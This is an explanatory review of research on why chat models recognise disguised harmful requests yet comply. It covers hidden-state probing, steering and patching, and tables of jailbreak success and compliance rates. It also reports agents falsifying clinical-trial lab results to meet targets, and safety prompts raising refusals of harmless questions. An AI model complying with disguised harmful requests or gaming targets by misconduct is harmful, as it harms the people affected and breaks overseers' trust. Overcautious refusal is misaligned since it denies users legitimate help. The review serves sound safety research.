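# Why language models can detect a harmful request and still answer it: evidence from hidden states and attention

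## Background: judging a request, answering it, and reading a model's internal states

Chat models, the language models behind conversational assistants, sometimes label a request harmful when asked to judge it but comply when a user makes the same request. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, give an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter model that Meta publishes for download. They tested it with a harmful request that an automatic method had altered to make models less likely to refuse. The model identified the harm when asked whether the text was harmful, but wrote a harmful response when it received the same text as an ordinary request in a separate run.

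The two runs use the same parameters and the same request, but the verdict from one run does not appear in the prompt of the other, so the model is not ignoring a judgement it has already given. The question is why the same parameters produce a correct label in one run and compliance in the other. Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *SDGO*, found this mismatch in nearly all of the seven models they tested, including the commercial GPT-4.1, so it is not limited to one small model.

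Papers on the subject usually call the model a discriminator when it judges a request and a generator when it answers one. Plainer names for these set-ups are judging mode and answering mode. In answering mode the prompt contains only the request, while in judging mode it also contains a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The discrimination-generation gap is the difference between how often a model labels harmful requests as harmful and how often it responds to them safely.

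### How a chat model turns a prompt into a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The eight-billion-parameter model in Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The vector that a model holds for one token after one layer is that token's hidden state, also called the residual stream activation. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the step from one layer to the next as

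h(l) = h(l−1) + Attn(l) + MLP(l)

where h(l) is the hidden state after layer l. The attention term brings in information from elsewhere in the text. Each layer has several attention heads. A head assigns a weight to the current token and to every earlier one, transforms their hidden states with a learned matrix, and adds the weighted sum to the current token's state. The MLP term (for multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) transforms one token's state with no input from the others, a point that *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) makes explicit.

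The formula leaves out two details. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives a longer version in which the MLP works on the state after attention has added its contribution, and *Weight Patching* (2026) includes the normalisation step that rescales the state beforehand. In every version, each head and each MLP adds a vector to a running total, so a researcher can remove or replace one contribution and see how the output changes. Attention weights alone can mislead, because a head can put a large weight on a token whose vector is small. Ferrando and colleagues report that researchers generally regard raw weights as unfaithful explanations of a model's behaviour.

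After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and selects the next token. It then appends that token to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole response R = r1, r2, r3, … to a prompt P is therefore a product:

p(R | P) = p(r1 | P) × p(r2 | r1, P) × p(r3 | r1, r2, P) × …

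A model generates a refusal token by token, as it does any other text. The refusal's opening words become part of the input for every later token, but the generation procedure does not require the model to keep refusing.

Before the user's text reaches the model, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where each turn begins and ends. In Llama 2, a closing marker follows the user's text. In Llama 3 and Qwen2, one marker ends the user's turn and a short header then opens the assistant's. Zhao and colleagues distinguish two positions in the wrapped text. The last instruction token (t_inst) is the final token of the user's own text. The last prompt token (t_post-inst) is the final token of the markers that follow it, and the model predicts the first token of its response from there.

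A token's attention covers only that token and the ones before it. The last instruction token can therefore carry information about the whole request, and the last prompt token can carry information about both the request and the closing markers that follow it.

There is evidence that models can gather the meaning of earlier words at a later position, although having access to those words does not guarantee it. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that information about a film review's tone collects on later, neutral tokens such as commas. When they erased the sentiment signal everywhere, the model lost 76 per cent of its above-chance accuracy at classifying reviews. Erasing it only at the commas removed 36 per cent.

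The closing markers also affect behaviour, although they contain no information about the request. When Zhao and colleagues deleted them, Llama-3-Instruct-8B refused 58.9 per cent of plainly harmful requests, down from 96 per cent. The refusal rate fell by about 15 percentage points for Llama-2-Chat-7B and about 17 for Qwen2-Instruct-7B.

Because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, the position of the judging question affects any comparison of the two modes. If a researcher adds the question after the request and changes nothing before it, the hidden states at the request's tokens are the same in both modes, and any difference must arise at later positions. If the question comes first, every hidden state in the request can change. The defence prompt that Ding and colleagues designed puts its safety instructions first.

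### Refusal training and disguised requests

A model trained only to predict text has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers add that tendency in later training, using example conversations and feedback on which responses people prefer, so that the model fulfils harmless requests and declines harmful ones. This refusal training leaves many models with a few stock phrases, such as "Sorry, I cannot".

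Models trained this way still refuse some harmless requests and answer some harmful ones. In one example that Zhao and colleagues print, Llama 3 refused to explain how to "strangle options", a trading strategy. Disguised requests, which papers call jailbreak prompts, are harmful requests that someone has reworded or wrapped in other text so that a model is less likely to refuse them. They are useful for testing because the underlying aim stays the same. If a model refuses the plain version but answers the disguised one, it can refuse that kind of request, so the failure must have something to do with the disguise.

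A simple way to score responses is to count one as a refusal if it contains any of a set list of phrases. Ding and colleagues point out in *SDGO* that a response can start with such a phrase and still turn harmful later, and they use a second language model to judge the content instead. A refusal may also be weak evidence that the model recognized the request as harmful. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), an audit of models that process images as well as text, scores refusal and recognition separately and calls a refusal "blind" if it gives no sign of why the request is unsafe. A badly degraded model that refuses in this way can look safe when responses are scored only as safe or unsafe.

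### Reading a property from hidden states

To find where in the network a model begins to represent harmful and harmless requests differently, researchers record its hidden states for many requests of both kinds, because its behaviour alone cannot show this. They then look for a direction, a vector in hidden-state space along which harmfulness varies.

The simplest recipe is the difference of means:

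v = (mean of the harmful states) − (mean of the harmless states)

As an example in two dimensions, suppose three harmful requests have hidden states (2, 2), (4, 3) and (6, 1), and three harmless ones have (3, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 0). The means are (4, 2) and (1, 1), and their difference is v = (3, 1). We score a new request with hidden state h = (3, 2) by multiplying the matching entries of v and h and adding the results. This gives the dot product, v·h = 3 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 11. The point halfway between the two means, (2.5, 1.5), scores 9. The new request scores higher, so it falls on the harmful side.

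On the same scale, the three harmful requests score 8, 15 and 19, and the harmless ones 10, 2 and 0. A cut-off at 9 misclassifies two of the six. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the ranking without using a cut-off. It is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The harmful item scores higher in eight of the nine harmful-harmless pairs here, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A high AUROC is therefore compatible with a fair number of errors if the cut-off is badly placed.

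Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a·b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Zhao and colleagues score a request by subtracting its cosine similarity to the harmless mean from its cosine similarity to the harmful mean. A positive result puts the request on the harmful side. For the point (3, 2) the score is roughly 0.992 − 0.981, or 0.01, which is narrowly on the harmful side and agrees with the dot product. The two methods disagree on the point (2, 1). It lies exactly in the direction of the harmful mean, so its cosine score is positive, but its dot product with v is 7, below the halfway mark. Claims that a model represents a request as harmful therefore depend to some extent on choices such as which score to use.

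A probe is a classifier that researchers train to read a property from hidden states. The logistic probe computes

p(harmful | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

and training adjusts the vector w and the number b until the probabilities fit the labels. The vector w is itself a direction, though one that training selects for separating the examples and not for connecting their averages.

Principal component analysis (PCA) uses no labels. It finds the direction u, of length 1, along which the projections u·h vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Researchers often plot only the first two directions. Ding and colleagues did this with the last token's hidden state in the final layer and fitted a logistic boundary between harmful and harmless requests. Such a plot leaves out thousands of dimensions, so groups that overlap in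 it may be well separated in the full space.

These methods can find nearly the same direction. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues found that the sentiment direction from the difference of means had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the one from a logistic probe and 0.95 with the one from PCA. This agreement suggests that the direction is a real feature of the data. It does not show that the model uses the direction, because a probe can detect information that has no effect on the output.

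### Intervening on hidden states

To find out whether a direction or a component affects behaviour, researchers change it during a run. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden state:

h′ = h + αv

In the example, adding v once to the harmless mean (1, 1) gives (4, 2), the harmful mean. When Tigges and colleagues added increasing amounts of the negative sentiment direction while a model continued a glowing film review, the continuations became steadily more hostile but stayed coherent. If the strength α is too large, it produces hidden states that no ordinary text would produce, and the model's behavior may then reveal little about how it normally works.

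Ablation removes something. A researcher can replace the output of a head or an MLP with zeros, or with its average over many inputs. To ablate a direction, one subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along it. With u as v scaled to length 1,

h′ = h − (h·u)u

For (3, 2) the result is (−0.3, 0.9), which scores 0 on v. The harmless mean scores 4, so the ablation has pushed the request past the typical harmless one. Replacing the component with an average would be a gentler test.

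Interchange, or patching, replaces an internal state in one run with the same state from another. Kulumba and colleagues describe the standard procedure as three runs. Their model switches from English to French when a certain Latin phrase appears in the prompt. The clean run contains the phrase, the corrupt run has noise in its place, and the patched run repeats the corrupt one with a single state copied over from the clean run. If D is the model's preference for French over English tokens,

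recovery (%) = 100 × (D_patched − D_corrupt) / (D_clean − D_corrupt)

If D is 6 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupt run and 4 in the patched run, the one copied state has restored 75 per cent of the effect. Copying from the corrupt run into the clean one tests whether the effect depends on that state. For harmful requests, a researcher can copy a hidden state from a judging-mode run into an answering-mode run and check whether the model now refuses.

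A researcher can also swap only the part of a state that lies along one direction. Tigges and colleagues did this in the model Pythia-1.4b, using the difference-of-means direction. The swap reversed 81.8 per cent of the model's predictions on template sentences like those used to find the direction, but only 17.4 per cent on real reviews. A direction that works on template sentences may capture only a small part of what the model uses on other text. Ferrando and colleagues add that later components sometimes compensate for a change, which can make an important component look unnecessary.

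A probe can also miss a signal that the model's output depends on. In the language-switching model, probes trained to tell French from English classified the text as English through most of the middle and later layers, right up to the point where the model produced French. Yet corrupting the last position at any of those layers prevented the switch. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal lies at right angles to the ordinary French direction, though they acknowledge that the French direction is poorly defined in those layers.

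### Three points at which a safe response can fail

A model that correctly labels a disguised request in judging mode but complies with it in answering mode may not recognise the harm at all when answering. Recognising harm here means forming hidden states that separate the request from harmless ones and that later parts of the network can use. The correct label doesn't show that this happens in answering mode, because asking the model to judge the request may trigger processing that would not otherwise take place. Some disguises do seem to work by preventing recognition. Zhao and colleagues found persuasive rewordings whose hidden states at the last instruction token fell on the harmless side.

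Alternatively, the model recognises the harm, but the signal does not reach the decision to refuse. Here, that decision means whatever in the hidden states makes the opening tokens of a refusal likely. Zhao and colleagues also report cases of this pattern, with other disguises, and argue that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. A probe at the last instruction token cannot establish this failure alone, because it may have found information that the network never uses when it responds. Establishing it also requires interventions that show the signal can change the response.

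The remaining possibility is that the signal arrives and the model begins with a refusal or a warning, but then goes on to answer the request. Each new token depends on the prompt and the text so far, and their relative influence can change as the response grows. A measurement at the last prompt token would count this case as a success, because the model was about to refuse at that point.

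## How large the gap is in behaviour

Ding and colleagues measured the gap in five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They used 500 disguised requests from ReNeLLM, an automatic rewriting method that Ding and others published in 2024. Each model received every request in judging mode and, separately, in answering mode. A GPT model from OpenAI then graded the responses using the same judging prompt.

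| Model | Labelled harmful | Answered safely | Gap (points) | Labelled harmful but answered unsafely | Unsafe answers among requests labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 53% | 14 | 26.4% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92% | 35% | 57 | 57.2% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 8% | 76 | 78.6% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 21% | 79 | 79.0% | 79% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 37% | 62 | 62.6% | 63% |

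The models refused undisguised harmful requests far more often than disguised ones. Ding and colleagues gave the three smaller models 50 undisguised harmful requests and searched the responses for refusal phrases. Qwen2.5-7B refused all of them, and Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each refused 92 per cent. The number before the B in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

The 14-point gap for Llama-3.1-8B looks modest, but it is a difference between two totals, and errors in opposite directions cancel. The model labelled 201 of the 500 requests harmful and answered them safely (40.2 per cent). It labelled another 132 harmful and answered them unsafely (26.4 per cent). It missed the harm in 63 that it nevertheless answered safely (12.6 per cent), and it failed in both modes on the remaining 104 (20.8 per cent). So

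gap = (40.2 + 26.4) − (40.2 + 12.6) = 26.4 − 12.6 = 13.8 points

The 63 safe answers without detection offset almost half of the 132 failures that the gap is meant to measure. Some of the 63 may be luck, since a model that misreads a task can write a harmless answer without noticing that the request is harmful. Scoring recognition separately, as *Compositional Unalignment* does, would help identify these cases. Ding and colleagues took the detection label from a separate run, so the model may also have recognised the harm while answering but missed it while judging.

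A more useful figure is the rate of unsafe answers among the requests that a model labelled harmful, which leaves out those it could not identify even when asked. For Llama-3.1-8B this rate is 26.4 / 66.6, or about 40 per cent, the lowest of the five models. Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 94 per cent of the requests that it had correctly labelled in the other run.

Model size has no consistent effect on this rate. It rises from 40 to 62 per cent from the smaller to the larger Llama model, but falls from 94 to 79 per cent from the smaller to the larger Qwen. The larger Llama judged requests better than the smaller one but answered them worse, while the larger Qwen improved at both. Qwen's gap still grew slightly, from 76 to 79 points, because its judging improved more than its answers. If we treat the 500 requests as independent, chance could move these rates by about five points either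 way, so the differences are probably real, though two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend.

Llama-3.1-8B answered safely 60 per cent of the time when it had labelled the request harmful and 38 per cent when it had missed the harm. For Llama-3.1-70B the figures were 38 and 7 per cent. In these two models, requests that were easier to judge also tended to get safer answers. Qwen2.5-7B did not follow this pattern. It answered safely in 27 of the 420 cases it had labelled harmful (6 per cent) and in 11 of the 80 it had missed (14 per cent). The other two models missed too few requests to compare.

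### How far to trust the measurement

All 500 requests were harmful, so a model that always says "harmful" would score 100 per cent at judging them. Qwen2.5-72B did score 100 per cent. If a model calls every request harmful whatever its content, its labels are not evidence that it recognises harm, and its rate of unsafe answers among detected requests is the same as its overall rate. To rule this out, researchers would need to give the model harmless requests in the same unusual formats and count how often it called them harmful.

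The same paper contains some indirect evidence on false alarms. Ding and colleagues compared their own defence with an older one that asks the model whether a text describes harmful behaviour and substitutes a refusal if the model answers yes. With the older defence, Gemma-2-9B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, fell from 69 to 50 per cent, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 75 to 59 per cent. Ding and colleagues suggest that the models were misclassifying harmless questions as harmful. The wording of a judging question therefore matters a good deal, and a high detection rate may partly reflect a tendency to answer yes.

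The paper's own defence prompt, SAGE, gives better results. It is an instruction to check a request for harm, refuse if there is any, and otherwise help. Qwen2.5-7B solved 93 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems both with and without SAGE, and its MMLU score fell from 72 to 71 per cent with the prompt. So the model can tell disguised requests from ordinary questions, but it may be reacting only to the odd format of the disguised requests, which none of the ordinary questions shared.

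The gap also depends on the disguise, so it makes little sense to give a figure for a model without naming the disguise used. Ding and colleagues chose ReNeLLM partly for its high success rate, which made low rates of safe answers likely from the start. When requests were disguised with DeepInception instead, Llama-3.1-8B labelled 100 per cent of them harmful but answered only 34 per cent safely, a gap of 66 percentage points, compared with 14 for the same model on ReNeLLM requests.

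Grading errors could also affect the measured gap. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) compared a panel of five model judges with human verdicts on whether an action was safe, and the panel agreed with the humans in 66 of 84 cases. If the GPT grader were wrong as often as the panel disagreed with the humans, and always in the same direction, the figure for safe answers would shift by about 21 points. This could erase the gap for Llama-3.1-8B, but not for the other four models, whose gaps are all above 50 points.

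Another experiment by Ding and colleagues suggests that the measured gap for Llama-3.1-8B is too small. They tested the model on ReNeLLM versions of 50 requests and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). The average was 4.50, so at most 12.5 per cent of the responses can have scored 1, even if all the rest scored 5. Yet the larger test counted 53 per cent of the model's answers as safe. The two tests used different prompts and grading instructions, and either difference could explain the discrepancy. A safe-answer rate near 12 per cent would put the gap at about 55 points, close to that of the larger Llama.

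These problems affect the size of the gap more than its existence. The strongest behavioural evidence that the models have an ability they fail to use comes from a test by Ding and colleagues, who kept the half of the SAGE prompt that asks the model to check for harm and deleted the instructions on what to do about it. On ReNeLLM requests, the average harm score fell from 4.50 to 1.30 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 4.86 to 1.98 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4.62 to 2.94 for Gemma-2-9B. With the full prompt, all three scored between 1 and 1.1. Asking for a check was nearly enough for Llama, but Gemma also needed to be told to refuse.

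### An earlier version of the finding

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported a similar gap in *Gaining Wisdom from Setbacks*, before Ding and colleagues, who write that, to the best of their knowledge, they are the first to explore it. The earlier paper also used the terms "discrimination" and "generation". Chen, Wang and colleagues gave 500 instructions on harmful subjects to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Alpaca, a small model without safety training. Each model then analysed the safety of its own responses. GPT-4 rated the responses and the analyses from 1 to 10, with human checks afterwards, and the analyses scored clearly higher in all three models.

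The comparison is looser than the later one. A rating of 7 does not mean the same thing for a critique as for an answer, and the models judged a finished response, where the harm is already visible, instead of a request. Ding and colleagues go further by testing the same request in both modes, including disguised requests, counting each combination of outcomes, and comparing the models' internal states. Their claim to be first is fair for these additions taken together, but not for the basic observation.

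Chen and colleagues also found that models wrote better critiques when the prompt warned that the answer might be harmful. A judging question that presupposes harm therefore makes a model appear better at recognising harm than a neutral question does. They also trained Alpaca on its own critiques along with ordinary examples, which raised its rate of harmless responses to a separate set of harmful instructions from 52.5 to 72.4 per cent. The rate reached 63 per cent with standard training on good examples.

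Alpaca shows this pattern even though it had no refusal training, so its gap can't be the result of a disguise defeating that training. Chen and colleagues think that judging may be easier than answering well. If so, some gap would be normal, and refusal training would have to close it.

### Requests without a disguise

*Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) tested whether models that identify a harm also refuse plain requests to help with it, as they should if disguised requests were the whole cause of the gap. The study used 140 scenarios, 20 in each of seven domains, and five open-weight models of 12 to 70 billion parameters. One version of each scenario asked the model to identify the harm and recommend protections, and the other asked for help committing it. Every model answered each version three times.

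Another language model, Gemma 3 27B, scored the responses on scales from 1 to 5. Bugaud counted a pair of model and scenario as "hypocrisy" if the model scored at least 4 for identifying the harm in one version and at least 3 for harmful guidance in the other. The hypocrisy rate in each domain is a share of all 100 pairs, including those where the model did not identify the harm. It therefore corresponds to the share of all requests in Ding and colleagues' test that were both labelled harmful and answered unsafely, not to the share of detected requests that were answered unsafely.

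| Domain | Identified the harm and gave guidance | Guidance scored 3 or more | Guidance scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 4% | 14.7% | 1.7% |
| Corruption | 13% | 21.7% | 3.3% |
| Environmental crime | 14% | 24.7% | 0.7% |
| Election manipulation | 14% | 25.0% | 9.3% |
| Labour exploitation | 39% | 49.7% | 5.7% |
| Scientific fraud | 53% | 69.7% | 21.7% |
| Surveillance | 79% | 85.7% | 56.7% |

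The rate for surveillance equals that of Qwen2.5-72B on disguised requests, even though the surveillance requests were not disguised. But the table also shows that the rates can depend heavily on the threshold. In the labour domain, almost half of the responses scored 3 or more for harmful guidance, while fewer than 6 per cent scored 4 or more. Most of the responses counted as compliance there gave only moderate help, so a stricter threshold would remove most of the 39 per cent. It would reduce the surveillance rate much less.

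Identification scores can also overstate how well models detect harm, because a prompt that tells a model to identify a harm tells it that there is one, much like the warnings in Chen and colleagues' experiment. A high score shows that the model can explain what is wrong with a practice, which is a weaker ability than noticing the harm unprompted.

Some of these cases may not be failures. A model can explain how workplace monitoring threatens civil liberties and still help an employer design it, just as a lawyer can disapprove of a contract and draft it. There is a contradiction only if the model was supposed to refuse. Bugaud notes that the domains with the least compliance have dedicated criminal laws and enforcement agencies in the United States, while scientific fraud and surveillance mostly do not. Within the labour domain, the models never gave substantial help with exploiting migrants,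 but gave it in 84.4 per cent of responses on monitoring workers. We would expect roughly this pattern if developers had trained models to refuse help with crimes and let users decide about lawful but objectionable activities.

The evidence does not settle whether they did. Bugaud chose the domains so that their legal status would vary, and lists other explanations for the pattern, including how often each subject appears in training data. The trafficking prompts also tended to name the crime outright, while the surveillance prompts did not. No human checked the scores, although a second model agreed with the first on 94.9 per cent of compliance verdicts in a sample of 140 responses. All five models ran in a compressed form, which may have changed how they refuse.

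One way to separate policy from failure is to ask the model both whether the request is harmful and whether a safe assistant should refuse it. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) did so with Qwen and Llama models that further training had made compliant. Some still said that a safe assistant should refuse requests they had fulfilled, while others no longer did. For the surveillance scenarios, if the model said that a safe assistant should help, that would remove the apparent contradiction between judging a request harmful and answering it.

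### Newer models

Bugaud repeated the test on five commercial models through GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, which adds its own instructions and filters. Averaged over the seven domains, harmful guidance fell to 12.6 per cent of responses for GPT-4.1, 9.0 for GPT-5.2 and 0.2 for Claude Opus 4.7. The figures offered for Bugaud's claim that the gap between knowledge and action "reappears strongly" in these models do not support it. They compare how often responses counted as compliant in the two versions of the prompt, and they show Claude Opus 4.7 discussing a harm when asked and then declining to help with it, as it should. The share of cases where it identified the harm and helped anyway must be close to zero.

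Low rates of harmful responses to direct requests do not carry over to every kind of task. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tested models on tasks such as translating harmful text supplied by the user. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 often processed the text. Harmful responses were less frequent when models were told to do a safety check before the task. This fits the results with half of the SAGE prompt, though such an instruction could also make a model more cautious in general.

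Shang and colleagues studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a file system. They cut off recorded tasks just before a risky decision and had 20 models write the next thought and action. In scenarios where no action could both fulfil the request and avoid the harm, about half of Llama-3.1-8B's actions were unsafe even when its written thought had spelled out the consequences. This warning was in the model's own text immediately before the action, unlike a verdict from a separate judging run.

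Most often, however, the models that acted unsafely had written nothing to suggest that they recognised the risk. The leading commercial models generally acted more safely when they assessed the risk in their thoughts. These comparisons are rough because the model judges matched human ratings of recognition in only 68 per cent of cases, and because the risks arose in ordinary work rather than from harmful requests.

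In the 2026 version of *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025), 12 models worked on tasks with a performance target that was hard to meet honestly. In one task, the agent could fill a clinical trial by altering patients' laboratory results. A panel of other models identified the runs that involved serious misconduct. When the models later judged records of their own work, they recognised between 61 per cent (gpt-oss-20b) and 96 per cent (Qwen3.6-Max-Preview) of those runs as unethical. The panel found no serious misconduct in Claude Opus 4.7's runs.

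These figures are the share of bad actions that the model recognised as bad, whereas the figures above for Ding and colleagues' models are the share of recognised requests that got a bad answer. In practice, the two measures give very different results. GPT-5.5 recognised 14 of its 17 bad runs, or 82 per cent, but only 17 of its 80 runs were bad. In Ding and colleagues' data, the share of bad answers in which the model had recognised the request as harmful was 56 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and 100 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B, so the newer agents fall in a similar range. But the newer agents were judging a completed record that showed the falsified data, and they may not have recognised the misconduct when they chose it.

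## What changes inside a model when it judges instead of answering

After their behavioural tests, Ding and colleagues compared the two modes inside Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They examined the hidden state from which each model predicts the start of its response, and measured how much each word of the prompt affects the output. Both measurements changed when they added an instruction to judge the request, and they regard these changes as a partial explanation of the gap. But the added instruction contains words about harm and refusal that the answering prompt lacks, and those words could alter the measurements even if the model recognised harm equally well in both modes.

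### Hidden states of plain and disguised requests

For the first comparison, Ding and colleagues took 100 harmless requests from AlpacaEval, a general test of how well models follow instructions, and 100 undisguised harmful ones from two public collections, AdvBench and JailbreakBench. They also produced 100 disguised requests with ReNeLLM, DeepInception, AutoDAN and CodeAttack, four methods that had worked well in their earlier tests. They used PCA to plot the final-layer state of each prompt's last token and fitted the logistic boundary to the two undisguised groups.

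In all three models, the plain harmful and plain harmless requests were easy to separate. The disguised requests had shifted from the harmful side towards the harmless side, and the judging instruction moved them back. Ding and colleagues conclude that a model confuses disguised requests with harmless ones when answering, and that the instruction restores its ability to tell them apart. They are more cautious about the link to behaviour, writing that the different states "could lead to the response gap".

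Ding and colleagues use plots and arrows to show which way the disguised requests moved, but they don't report how many crossed the boundary. Reporting the result for each request would have been more informative. Llama-3.1-8B labelled only 67 per cent of ReNeLLM requests harmful, so if the hidden states explain the labels, the requests it missed should have stayed on the harmless side even with the instruction.

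The first result, that a straight boundary can separate harmful from harmless requests in a model's hidden states, was already known. Ding and colleagues cite three 2024 papers for it, by Lin and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and Zheng and colleagues. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) had also reported the effect of disguises, using a different measure, the cosine similarity between a harmfulness direction and the hidden state at each token. At the end of the instruction, most disguises had reduced this similarity well below its level for undisguised harmful questions.

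One disguise, however, reduced the similarity less in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, yet succeeded 96.88 per cent of the time. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* suggests that such a disguise may strengthen the model's tendency to be helpful until it outweighs the harm that the model still detects.

### What the final layer can show

The choice of layer matters here, because the final hidden state determines the scores for the next token and so necessarily reflects how the response will begin. For any two candidate tokens a and b,

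log [p(a) / p(b)] = (u_a − u_b)·h

where h is the final hidden state after rescaling, and u_a and u_b are the vectors that the model uses to score the two tokens. Let a be the first token of a stock refusal and b the first token of an ordinary answer. If the right-hand side is 3, the model favours the refusal by about 20 to 1, and if it is −3, it favours the answer by the same odds. The vector u_a − u_b is therefore a direction that separates requests the model is about to refuse from those it is about to answer. It would separate them even if the final state contained no trace of harm beyond its effect on the opening word.

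The harmful and harmless requests that Ding and colleagues used to fit their boundary probably also differed in whether the models answered them. In their test of 50 undisguised harmful requests, the same three models had refused between 92 and 100 per cent, and chat models answer most harmless requests. A line between harmful and harmless requests is then almost the same as a line between refused and answered ones. Ding and colleagues chose methods of disguising requests that tend to get answers from models. We would therefore expect the final states for the disguised requests to lie near those for other answered requests, whatever the earlier layers contained.

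The result is therefore weak evidence of where the failure occurs. The final state would resemble that of a harmless request if the model never recognised the harm, but it could look the same if the model recognised the harm in its middle layers and the signal did not reach the decision to refuse. The word "confuses" implies the first explanation. Other evidence favours the second in at least some cases, since *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found internal signs of harm that remained when requests were disguised, mainly in models of seven or eight billion parameters.

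The final state seems to contain more than the opening word. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), whose method Ding and colleagues adopted, studied eight seven-billion-parameter chat models. Several often complied with harmful questions, including openchat-3.5, which complied with 67 per cent of them. The final-layer states for harmful and harmless questions still formed largely separate groups, which would be hard to explain if the state reflected only whether the model was about to refuse.

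Zheng and colleagues also matched their harmful and harmless questions more closely than Ding and colleagues did. They generated the questions in pairs that shared a verb. For example, a question about how to construct a false narrative might be paired with one about how to construct a sturdy bridge. The harmful questions averaged 14.0 tokens and the harmless ones 13.8. Ding and colleagues took their two groups from unrelated collections, so their boundary may partly reflect differences in style or length. The disguised requests differ in format from both groups, and a boundary fitted to plain requests may not mean the same thing when applied to them.

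### Better recognition or a general push towards refusal

Safety prompts are standing instructions, placed before the user's text, that tell a model to avoid harmful content. Zheng and colleagues considered two explanations for why they work. The prompts might help models tell harmful questions from harmless ones, or models might already be able to do so and the prompts might simply make them refuse more often. To decide between these explanations, they plotted harmful and harmless questions without a safety prompt and with each of three safety prompts. They also fitted two boundaries, one between harmful and harmless questions and one based on how often the model refused each question in 20 attempts.

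The safety prompts moved both groups in similar directions, generally towards more refusal, without noticeably increasing the separation between them. The responses changed accordingly. The table gives the share of questions on which each model complied or refused, with and without the safety prompt that Meta published for Llama 2.

| Model | Complied with harmful questions: no prompt | With prompt | Refused harmless questions: no prompt | With prompt |
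|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-2-chat | 0% | 0% | 4% | 21% |
| codellama-instruct | 4% | 1% | 6% | 20% |
| vicuna-v1.5 | 21% | 5% | 1% | 8% |
| orca-2 | 54% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| mistral-instruct-v0.1 | 65% | 20% | 0% | 5% |
| mistral-instruct-v0.2 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| openchat-3.5 | 67% | 12% | 0% | 2% |
| openchat-3.5-1210 | 58% | 3% | 0% | 1% |

The same thing may have happened in Ding and colleagues' experiment. They report how the judging instruction moved disguised requests, but not how it moved harmless ones. If it moved both equally far, it made every prompt look more harmful without helping the model tell disguised requests from harmless ones.

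A made-up scale shows why the comparison with harmless requests is necessary. Suppose the model refuses anything above a boundary at 0, harmless requests are at −4, and disguised ones are at −1. An instruction that adds 3 to every prompt moves the disguised requests to 2 and the harmless ones to −1. The model now refuses the disguised requests and still answers the harmless ones, but the distance between the groups is still 3. An instruction that improved recognition might also move the disguised requests to 2 but leave the harmless ones at −4, which would double the distance. A plot of only the disguised requests would show the same shift from −1 to 2 in both cases.

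The quantity to measure is therefore the change in the distance between the groups:

change = (disguised − harmless, in judging mode) − (disguised − harmless, in answering mode)

It is 0 for the first instruction and 3 for the second.

SAGE hardly affected Qwen2.5-7B's scores on mathematics problems and exam questions, which rules out a push towards refusal so strong that the model refuses everything. A milder general push is still possible, because harmless questions can start far enough from the refusal boundary that the model still answers them. With orca-2, for example, the safety prompt cut compliance with harmful questions from 54 to 2 per cent, while refusals of harmless questions rose only from 0 to 4 per cent.

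The parallel is imperfect. Zheng and colleagues used plain questions in this analysis, which the models could already separate, so a prompt had little room to improve recognition. Disguised requests leave more room. A general safety prompt also differs from an instruction to examine one particular request. Their result makes a shared shift a serious possibility for the judging instruction, but only the missing measurements on harmless requests can show whether it occurred.

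The wording of the instruction is another possible cause. The last token attends to the instruction as well as the request, so a prompt that discusses danger and refusal might resemble other harmful prompts for that reason alone. SAGE puts its instructions before the request, so they may also have changed the request's hidden states. Ding and colleagues did not separate the effect of asking for a judgement from the effect of adding text about danger and refusal.

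### Which words affect the output

The second comparison concerns what Ding and colleagues call attention. They delete a word from the prompt, run the model again, and treat the change in the output as a measure of the word's importance. This measure does not use the weights that attention heads assign to earlier tokens.

They took the method from *PromptRobust* (2023), a study of how small changes to a prompt affect a model's accuracy. It defines the importance of word i as

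s_i = | L(x, y) − L(x without word i, y) |

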